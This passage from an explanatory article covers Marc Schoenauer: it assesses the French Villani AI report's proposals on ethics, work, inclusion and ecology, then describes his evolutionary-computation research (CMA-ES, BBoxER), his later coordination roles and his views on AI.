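The charge is only partly fair. Testing a site with thousands of CVs and compensating victims are practical measures. Villani's team also asked whether machines should be kept out of some decisions, and wanted the public to take part in the ethics committee. But they gave affected people no power to stop a project, and much of the ethics part lists things the state "could" do, with no budget or deadline.

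Other critics thought France already talked too much about ethics. Besse and colleagues wondered whether the report was naive and quoted Antoine Petit, head of the CNRS, who had warned against France becoming a specialist in AI ethics while the United States and China did business. The worry about priorities is reasonable, but the first-phase budget suggests that ethics was not what held French companies back.

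### Work

Forecasts of job losses varied widely. An Oxford study estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk. For France, the consultancy Roland Berger estimated 42%, while the country's employment advisory council estimated 10% and expected far more jobs to change substantially. Villani's team did not choose between these forecasts, and proposed a permanent public laboratory to study which tasks were changing and test ways to help the workers affected. It would involve the state, unions and local authorities, and manage part of a €15 billion training plan. Advisers would approach people in threatened jobs before they lost them. These proposals went well beyond avoiding unrest, which Schoenauer says was the economics ministry's only concern.

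In 2021 the labour ministry and Inria founded LaborIA, which studies how AI affects work. It is closer to the research the report proposed than to the retraining. The Cour des comptes found that the state had done little or nothing in the first phase to support the sectors most affected by AI. In 2025 the auditors still listed preparing for labour-market changes among the challenges that policy had neglected.

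The team's list of jobs exposed to automation has also aged badly. Manual work dominated the list, with cleaners alone making up 21% of the total. The team advised schools to teach creativity as the skill that machines would complement. AI has since become very good at writing, programming and making images, while cleaning remains hard to automate. The team did warn that the line between creative humans and uncreative machines was fading and that no occupation was safe.

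They also worried about the quality of the jobs that remained. In some warehouses, workers did little but follow a machine's orders. A "positive complementarity" index would show whether a company's use of AI developed its employees' abilities or reduced them to following orders. Companies would discuss the subject in compulsory negotiations with unions, and new legislation would cover risks such as being able to talk to colleagues only through a machine. But the team left the difficult task of working out what the index would measure to unions, researchers and the state.

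The team considered who should pay for training. French companies contribute according to their payroll, so a start-up with 50 employees could sell driving software to a carmaker with tens of thousands, take much of the value of each car and pay almost nothing towards retraining the carmaker's staff. Software already accounted for 40% of a car's value, and the team thought this could reach 70% within ten years. They rejected a robot tax because it would discourage AI, would be hard to define and might fall on the carmaker instead of the software company.

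The Villani mission proposed negotiations on funding training among all the companies that contribute to a final product, with one or two trials under the International Labour Organization or European-style sector committees. The diagnosis is convincing, but a software company that gains from the current system has little reason to negotiate, especially if it is based abroad. French training contributions still depend on payroll.

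### Inclusion

Women made up 33% of the digital workforce, but only 12% when support and general roles were excluded. Villani's team wanted women to make up 40% of students on digital courses by 2025, with grants or a quality label for institutions that reached that share quickly. They had evidence that this was possible, since the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had raised the share of women in computing from 6% to 38% in a year, and Carnegie Mellon had raised it from 7% in 1995 to 39% in 2000. Both had committed leaders and programmes designed for women. Labels and grants reward success without creating such programmes, and France was still well short of 40% when the deadline passed.

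The other main concern was the roughly 12 million people in France who struggle with online public services. The team proposed an AI platform that would match a request in everyday language to the right administrative procedure and help the user complete it. Users would have the right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, and to ask for human help. Each automated service would set aside part of its budget and staff time for that help, so that the savings from automation would not harm the people least able to use it.

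The AI Act now requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. But the auditors found that the French administration was behind in its use of AI and that measures for the wider public had not been a priority.

### Ecology

The team started from two alarming forecasts. One was that computing would need more energy by 2040 than the world produces, and the other was that digital technology could use 20% to 50% of the world's electricity by 2030. With 2030 close, even 20% looks far too high. But the team's warning about rebound effects remains useful. If AI makes an activity cheaper or more efficient, people may do more of it and cancel the savings.

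The Villani report proposed that Ademe, the environment agency, collect data on the footprint of digital products and offer the public a simple calculator for comparing them. The culture ministry later built a similar tool for chatbots, compar:IA, which lets people compare answers from different models and see estimates of the energy used.

The team placed much of its hope for hardware in neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by keeping memory and computation close together and accepting less precise calculations. IBM's TrueNorth used 20 milliwatts per square centimetre, 5,000 times less than the 100 watts used by conventional computers. But it could only run networks trained elsewhere, so it did not reduce the energy needed for training. The Cour des comptes reports significant progress on frugal AI, which needs less data and energy, but mixed results for AI built into devices. It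 also lists components among the areas that policy has not covered enough.

Finally, Villani's team wanted the state to open its data on weather, farming, energy, transport, biodiversity and waste to European researchers and companies, ideally before 2019, which left nine months. They also wanted to stop foreign companies from using the data to take over markets such as home renovation, but this is difficult once the data are open to everyone. Access to data is another challenge that the auditors still considered neglected in 2025.

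## Schoenauer's research, later posts and own views on AI

Schoenauer spent most of his career on evolutionary computation, which is useful when people can test a solution but can't calculate the best one directly. He came late to explainability, which is now a topic in his research team and which the Villani report recommended the state fund.

### How evolutionary computation works

An evolutionary algorithm creates varied candidates at random, tests them all and starts the next round from the best ones.

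Suppose the task is to make x² as small as possible. The answer is 0, but the algorithm can only try values and compare the results. It starts from a mean of 4 and draws four values around it: 2.7, 3.1, 4.6 and 5.2. Their squares are about 7.3, 9.6, 21.2 and 27.0, so it keeps 2.7 and 3.1 and averages them for a new mean of 2.9. It then draws four more values around 2.9 and repeats the process, moving towards 0.

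The algorithm used only the order of the squares, not their exact values. It also didn't need the slope of x², whereas the usual way of training a neural network relies on slopes, or gradients. It can therefore work with a black box, such as an engineering simulator or a person who can say only which of two designs is better. However, it needs a large number of tests, which usually grows with the number of variables.

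The example doesn't specify how far from the mean to draw the values. Small steps make progress slow, while large ones overshoot once the mean is close to 0. With several variables, the direction of the steps matters too. If the good solutions lie along a narrow diagonal valley, most samples from a round cloud will land on the valley's sides.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns both the size and the shape of the cloud. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced it in 1996. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES*, write each sample as

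x = m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the mean, σ is the step size and N(0, C) is a random draw whose shape depends on the matrix C. The algorithm keeps a running record of how the mean has moved. If the mean has travelled further than it would by chance, the recent moves probably point the same way, so the algorithm increases σ. Otherwise it reduces σ. It also stretches C in the directions where good samples have appeared, which gradually turns the cloud to lie along the valley.

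CMA-ES also gives better samples more weight. With one variable, it draws four samples by default and keeps two, as in the example, but the better of the two gets about 80% of the weight, which would make the new mean about 2.8 instead of 2.9.

### From shape design to tuning algorithms

Schoenauer came across genetic algorithms, an early form of evolutionary computation, at a machine learning conference in Austin in 1990. He told Inria Alumni that he had spent much of the previous decade setting up computer networks for his laboratory and that his lack of publications was becoming a problem. He began applying the new methods to shape optimisation, for example to find a part that is light but doesn't bend too much. Classical methods adjust a starting design gradually and can get stuck with a poor one. In his 2023 CV, Schoenauer wrote that random search could overcome these limits. His page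 at LRI, a computer science laboratory at Université Paris-Sud, lists a project on evolving chairs.

In 2003 he and his life partner Michèle Sebag, a machine learning researcher, founded the TAO team at Inria's new Saclay centre. Inria wanted one head, but they insisted on sharing the job. The team's name stood for learning and optimisation, which Schoenauer considers two aspects of the same thing. Training a model is a search for the parameters that give the smallest error, and a search algorithm can learn from its earlier attempts. He says this connection is obvious now but was original then. The team became TAU in 2017.

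Schoenauer counts CMA-ES and the Go program MoGo among TAO's successes, but he did not invent either. CMA-ES predates TAO by seven years, and the team helped it mature after recruiting Anne Auger in 2006 and Hansen in 2009. Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud developed MoGo in 2006, two years after Teytaud joined TAO. MoGo simulated many games to decide which moves to explore further. Schoenauer describes it as a precursor of DeepMind's programs, which is fair, since AlphaGo combined a similar search with neural networks.

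Schoenauer's work moved towards choosing and tuning algorithms automatically. In 2008, he wrote a paper with Luis DaCosta, Álvaro Fialho and Sebag on choosing between different ways of varying candidates during a search. Their method favours options that have worked well recently while still trying the others. The paper won an award for ten-year impact in 2018. His CV also lists competition wins from 2017, which LRI credits to his doctoral students François Gonard and Nacim Belkhir.

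The 2014 paper with Ilya Loshchilov, Sebag and Hansen, which won a best paper award, used one CMA-ES to tune another while it ran. CMA-ES has learning rates that control how quickly it reshapes its cloud of samples, and users normally keep them fixed. The second CMA-ES adjusted three of these rates. After each round, it searched for rates that would have made the best samples more likely. Because one lucky sample could distort the probabilities, the team compared rankings instead.

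They reported results on four standard test functions with 10 and 20 variables, drawing 100 samples per round, about ten times the default. The new version generally did about as well as ordinary CMA-ES and was up to 1.5 times faster on one function. The gain is modest, though the default rates already came from long theoretical work and testing. The more useful finding may be that the best rates change during a search. Fast reshaping helps at first, but the cloud should stay stable near the optimum. Users still have to choose the number of samples.

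Optimisation has since almost disappeared from the team. Auger and Hansen left to set up their own group in 2016, and Teytaud, Yann Ollivier and Isabelle Guyon left for technology companies. The Villani report had warned about this kind of loss. One of the team's main subjects is now AI for numerical simulation, which takes Schoenauer back to the field he started in. In a 2022 slide deck, he described how another Inria team, Mimesis, simulates the deformation of a patient's liver during keyhole surgery. The standard equations take too long to solve during an operation, so the team trains a neural network on solutions computed beforehand.

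### Improving a language model by comparison

Schoenauer returned to evolutionary methods in *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2025), a paper on language models on which he is the fourth of seven authors. He and his co-authors try to improve an already trained model without exposing the data they use.

Developers usually adjust such a model with gradients, which can leave traces of individual examples in it. BBoxER, the method of Labiad and colleagues, makes a small random change to the model, tests the new version on all the examples and passes the search algorithm a single bit of information, which records whether that version did better than an earlier one. After 150 comparisons the model has received 150 bits, about enough to store 19 letters, so it can't memorise much.

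This also limits overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but not on new ones. With s examples and b comparisons, the probability that measured and true accuracy differ by ε or more is at most

2 · 2ᵇ · exp(−2sε²)

The team used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 7,473 for training. For 150 comparisons, the formula limits the difference to about 8.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Theory rarely gives a useful limit for language models, but this one is larger than the team's improvements, so the results on separate test problems are better evidence that the method works.

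After 300 comparisons, accuracy on the test problems rose by an average of 1.7 points for the basic version of Llama 3.1-8B and 3.6 points for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. One run with a different set-up gained 7.1 points. The team also measured how well an attacker could tell which problems the model had trained on, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy gain (points) | Attack score |
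|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5 passes through the data | 7.88 | 0.797 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 2 passes | 3.79 | 0.608 |
| BBoxER, 1,200 comparisons | 3.87 | 0.505 |
| Fine-tuning with added privacy protection | 2.05 | 0.540 |
| BBoxER, 300 comparisons | 1.97 | 0.499 |

BBoxER leaked less information at similar accuracy, but longer fine-tuning improved accuracy about twice as much as the best BBoxER run in this comparison. BBoxER also needs a full pass through the dataset for each comparison it makes. Labiad and colleagues present it as an addition to gradient training, not a replacement.

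Their guarantee against poisoning, where an attacker corrupts part of the data, is too weak to be useful at this scale. They show that the chance of an attack changing the final model is at most b(2m + 1)/√(2πs), where m is the number of corrupted answers per comparison. For 150 comparisons on GSM8K and a single corrupted answer, the bound is about 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% would take about 13 million examples. The guarantee could matter for a company that collects feedback from a very large number of users, one of the uses the team has in mind.

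Evolutionary computation also has a use in AI that doesn't depend on random steps. Language models can propose the candidates while an evolutionary algorithm selects among them, as Yong-Hyuk Kim describes in *Volume 18, Issue 2* (2025) of SIGEvolution, the newsletter of a research group that Schoenauer chaired from 2015 to 2019. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this approach to improve computer programs.

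### Posts after the Villani report

Schoenauer says that the Villani report made him extremely visible in AI, in France and in Europe, and that requests to represent Inria followed. Inria made him its deputy scientific director for AI, probably to formalise these roles, he thinks. The post's scope was poorly defined, he says, because everyone was working on AI by then. His 2023 CV gives January 2019 as the start of the post, but a short biography of May 2025 on his web pages gives 2020 to 2024. In the alumni interview he says he became a deputy director in 2019 and that Inria created the AI post in 2020, which may explain the difference. He retired in 2024 and became an emeritus researcher. By early 2025 Karteek Alahari held the post, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025).

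He led Inria's part in two European projects. TAILOR, which Fredrik Heintz coordinated from Linköping University in Sweden, was a network for trustworthy AI that combined learning, optimisation and reasoning. It began in 2020 and ended in 2023 according to his project list, or 2024 according to the interview. VISION, which he dates to 2021–2024, helped the European networks of AI research centres work together.

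From 2022 to 2025 he was scientific coordinator of Adra-e, a project with 15 partners, according to DFKI's *Adra-e*. It supported the European Union's partnership with industry and researchers on AI, data and robotics. In CORDIS's *Increasing trust and adoption of artificial intelligence, data and robotics*, the project's members call it the partnership's "operational arm". By June 2025 they had organised two large forums and two summits, published two books and 35 newsletters, and set up an online centre to raise awareness of AI, according to CORDIS's *AI, Data and Robotics ecosystem*. They state that the project did not advance the technology itself. They also say it contributed to European sovereignty in AI, but support this mainly with a list of events and services.

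Adra, the association on the private side of the partnership, also advises the European Commission on what research to fund. *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) proposes six priorities, including trustworthy general-purpose AI and tools to help developers comply with the law. Schoenauer is one of about twenty contributors, but the editors do not say who wrote which parts.

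### Choosing the projects of PEPR IA

Schoenauer probably had more influence over PEPR IA, France's €73 million programme for fundamental AI research. He co-led it for Inria, with François Terrier for the CEA and Jamal Atif for the CNRS. The government gave them two months to design it. They consulted the research community and received 252 responses, from which they and five experts drew nine project topics, according to LRI's *PEPR IA*. Independent experts and then the national research agency approved the plans.

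The nine projects bring together more than 50 research teams and will hire more than 150 doctoral students. Three-quarters of the subjects are familiar from debates about safe and affordable AI: learning with less data and energy, causality, robustness, formal verification, and chips designed for AI. Another project works on the mathematics of neural networks. Peyre gives the launch date as 25 March 2024, more than two years after the consultation.

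The government's letter to the three organisations must date from December 2021. LRI puts it in December 2022, but also says that the pilots submitted their plans in March 2022, and Schoenauer remembers accepting the role at the end of 2021. The CNRS gives the programme's length as six years in *Launch of an Artificial Intelligence research programme* and five in *The 'Artificial Intelligence' acceleration PEPR*.

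LRI explains the lack of a generative AI project by saying that the subject was still little known when the pilots designed the programme. This is only partly convincing, because Schoenauer's own slides from March 2022 mention language models with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, although he calls them "nodes". He knew about the technology, but like many researchers he may not have expected it to spread so quickly. The pilots later drafted two further calls that covered generative AI, one for mathematicians and one for the humanities and social sciences. ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025) lists the projects from the mathematics call that were proposed for funding in December 2025.

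Nearly all of this work was research coordination rather than making or enforcing rules for AI. As a PEPR IA pilot, he helped decide which subjects received public money, but he had no authority over companies or their products. Inria hosts one of three national centres linked to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, as explained in *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Neither his 2023 CV nor his 2025 biography mentions a role there.

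### What he has said about AI

Schoenauer has published few opinions on AI outside his research. The most detailed are in the slides from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. He signed them with a colleague and used them to present Inria's strategy, so they may not express his personal view on every point.

In the slides *AI@INRIA*, Schoenauer and Lefèvre (2022) list the main open problems in machine learning, including learning without labelled examples, learning continuously, choosing the right algorithm and needing less data. They also list what they call all aspects of trust: explainability, transparency, fairness, robustness, verification and certification. Language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text, and AI systems can do much of the work of choosing and tuning algorithms, but nobody has yet found a general way to explain or certify the largest models.

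On language, Schoenauer and Lefèvre wanted to reconcile machine learning with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. They also asked about a return to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. This may hint at doubt about whether language models understand anything, but one question on a slide is weak evidence. Combining machine learning with symbolic methods has worked well in mathematics, where language models write proofs and a symbolic program checks every step.

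Their clearest comment on hype is that AI research was going through an "exuberant and irrational" boom, with more than 9,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. Submissions passed 21,000 in 2025. The progress of AI since 2022 makes the interest in the field look much less irrational than it did then, though too many papers can overwhelm reviewers.

They also worried that large technology companies were spending more on machines and people for fundamental research than public institutions could, and were hiring researchers away from public laboratories. They thought academic freedom was no longer enough to keep researchers there. The later BBoxER paper supports this concern, as four of its seven authors worked at Meta, including Teytaud, TAO's first recruit, and Mathurin Videau, who also had a post at Université Paris-Saclay.

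Schoenauer gave his more personal views in the alumni interview of February 2026. He describes his team's current subjects as "good AI", by which he means explainability and causality, frugality, and finding and correcting bias. He does not offer these research topics as a complete account of what would make AI good for society. He does not discuss whether people could lose control of very capable systems.

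Schoenauer has recently worked on one of these topics, causality. A hospital may want to know whether a patient would have recovered without a treatment, but it can never observe both outcomes for the same person. This makes it hard to check whether an AI system has the right answer. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, gets around the problem by generating artificial worlds in which the true causes are known. Researchers can then test methods on what happens, what would happen after an intervention and what would have happened had something been different. These tests can expose a method's weaknesses, but a method that passes them may still fail in a real hospital.

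Asked which values he shares with Inria, Schoenauer named academic freedom, especially for research with no immediate use, and open science, which he thinks "should not even be up for debate". In 2026 his view on open science conflicts with the practice of the companies behind the strongest AI models, which keep the models' parameters and much of their research secret. Openness also matters for his own work, since the BBoxER experiments were possible only because Meta and Alibaba had released their models' parameters.

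He also values small research teams that control their own money, though he fears this way of working is out of date. He advises young AI researchers to study one or two narrow subjects in depth, even if their approach looks crazy at first, rather than try to cover the whole field. His management duties left him too little time to read new research, and he kept up with it mainly through his doctoral students.
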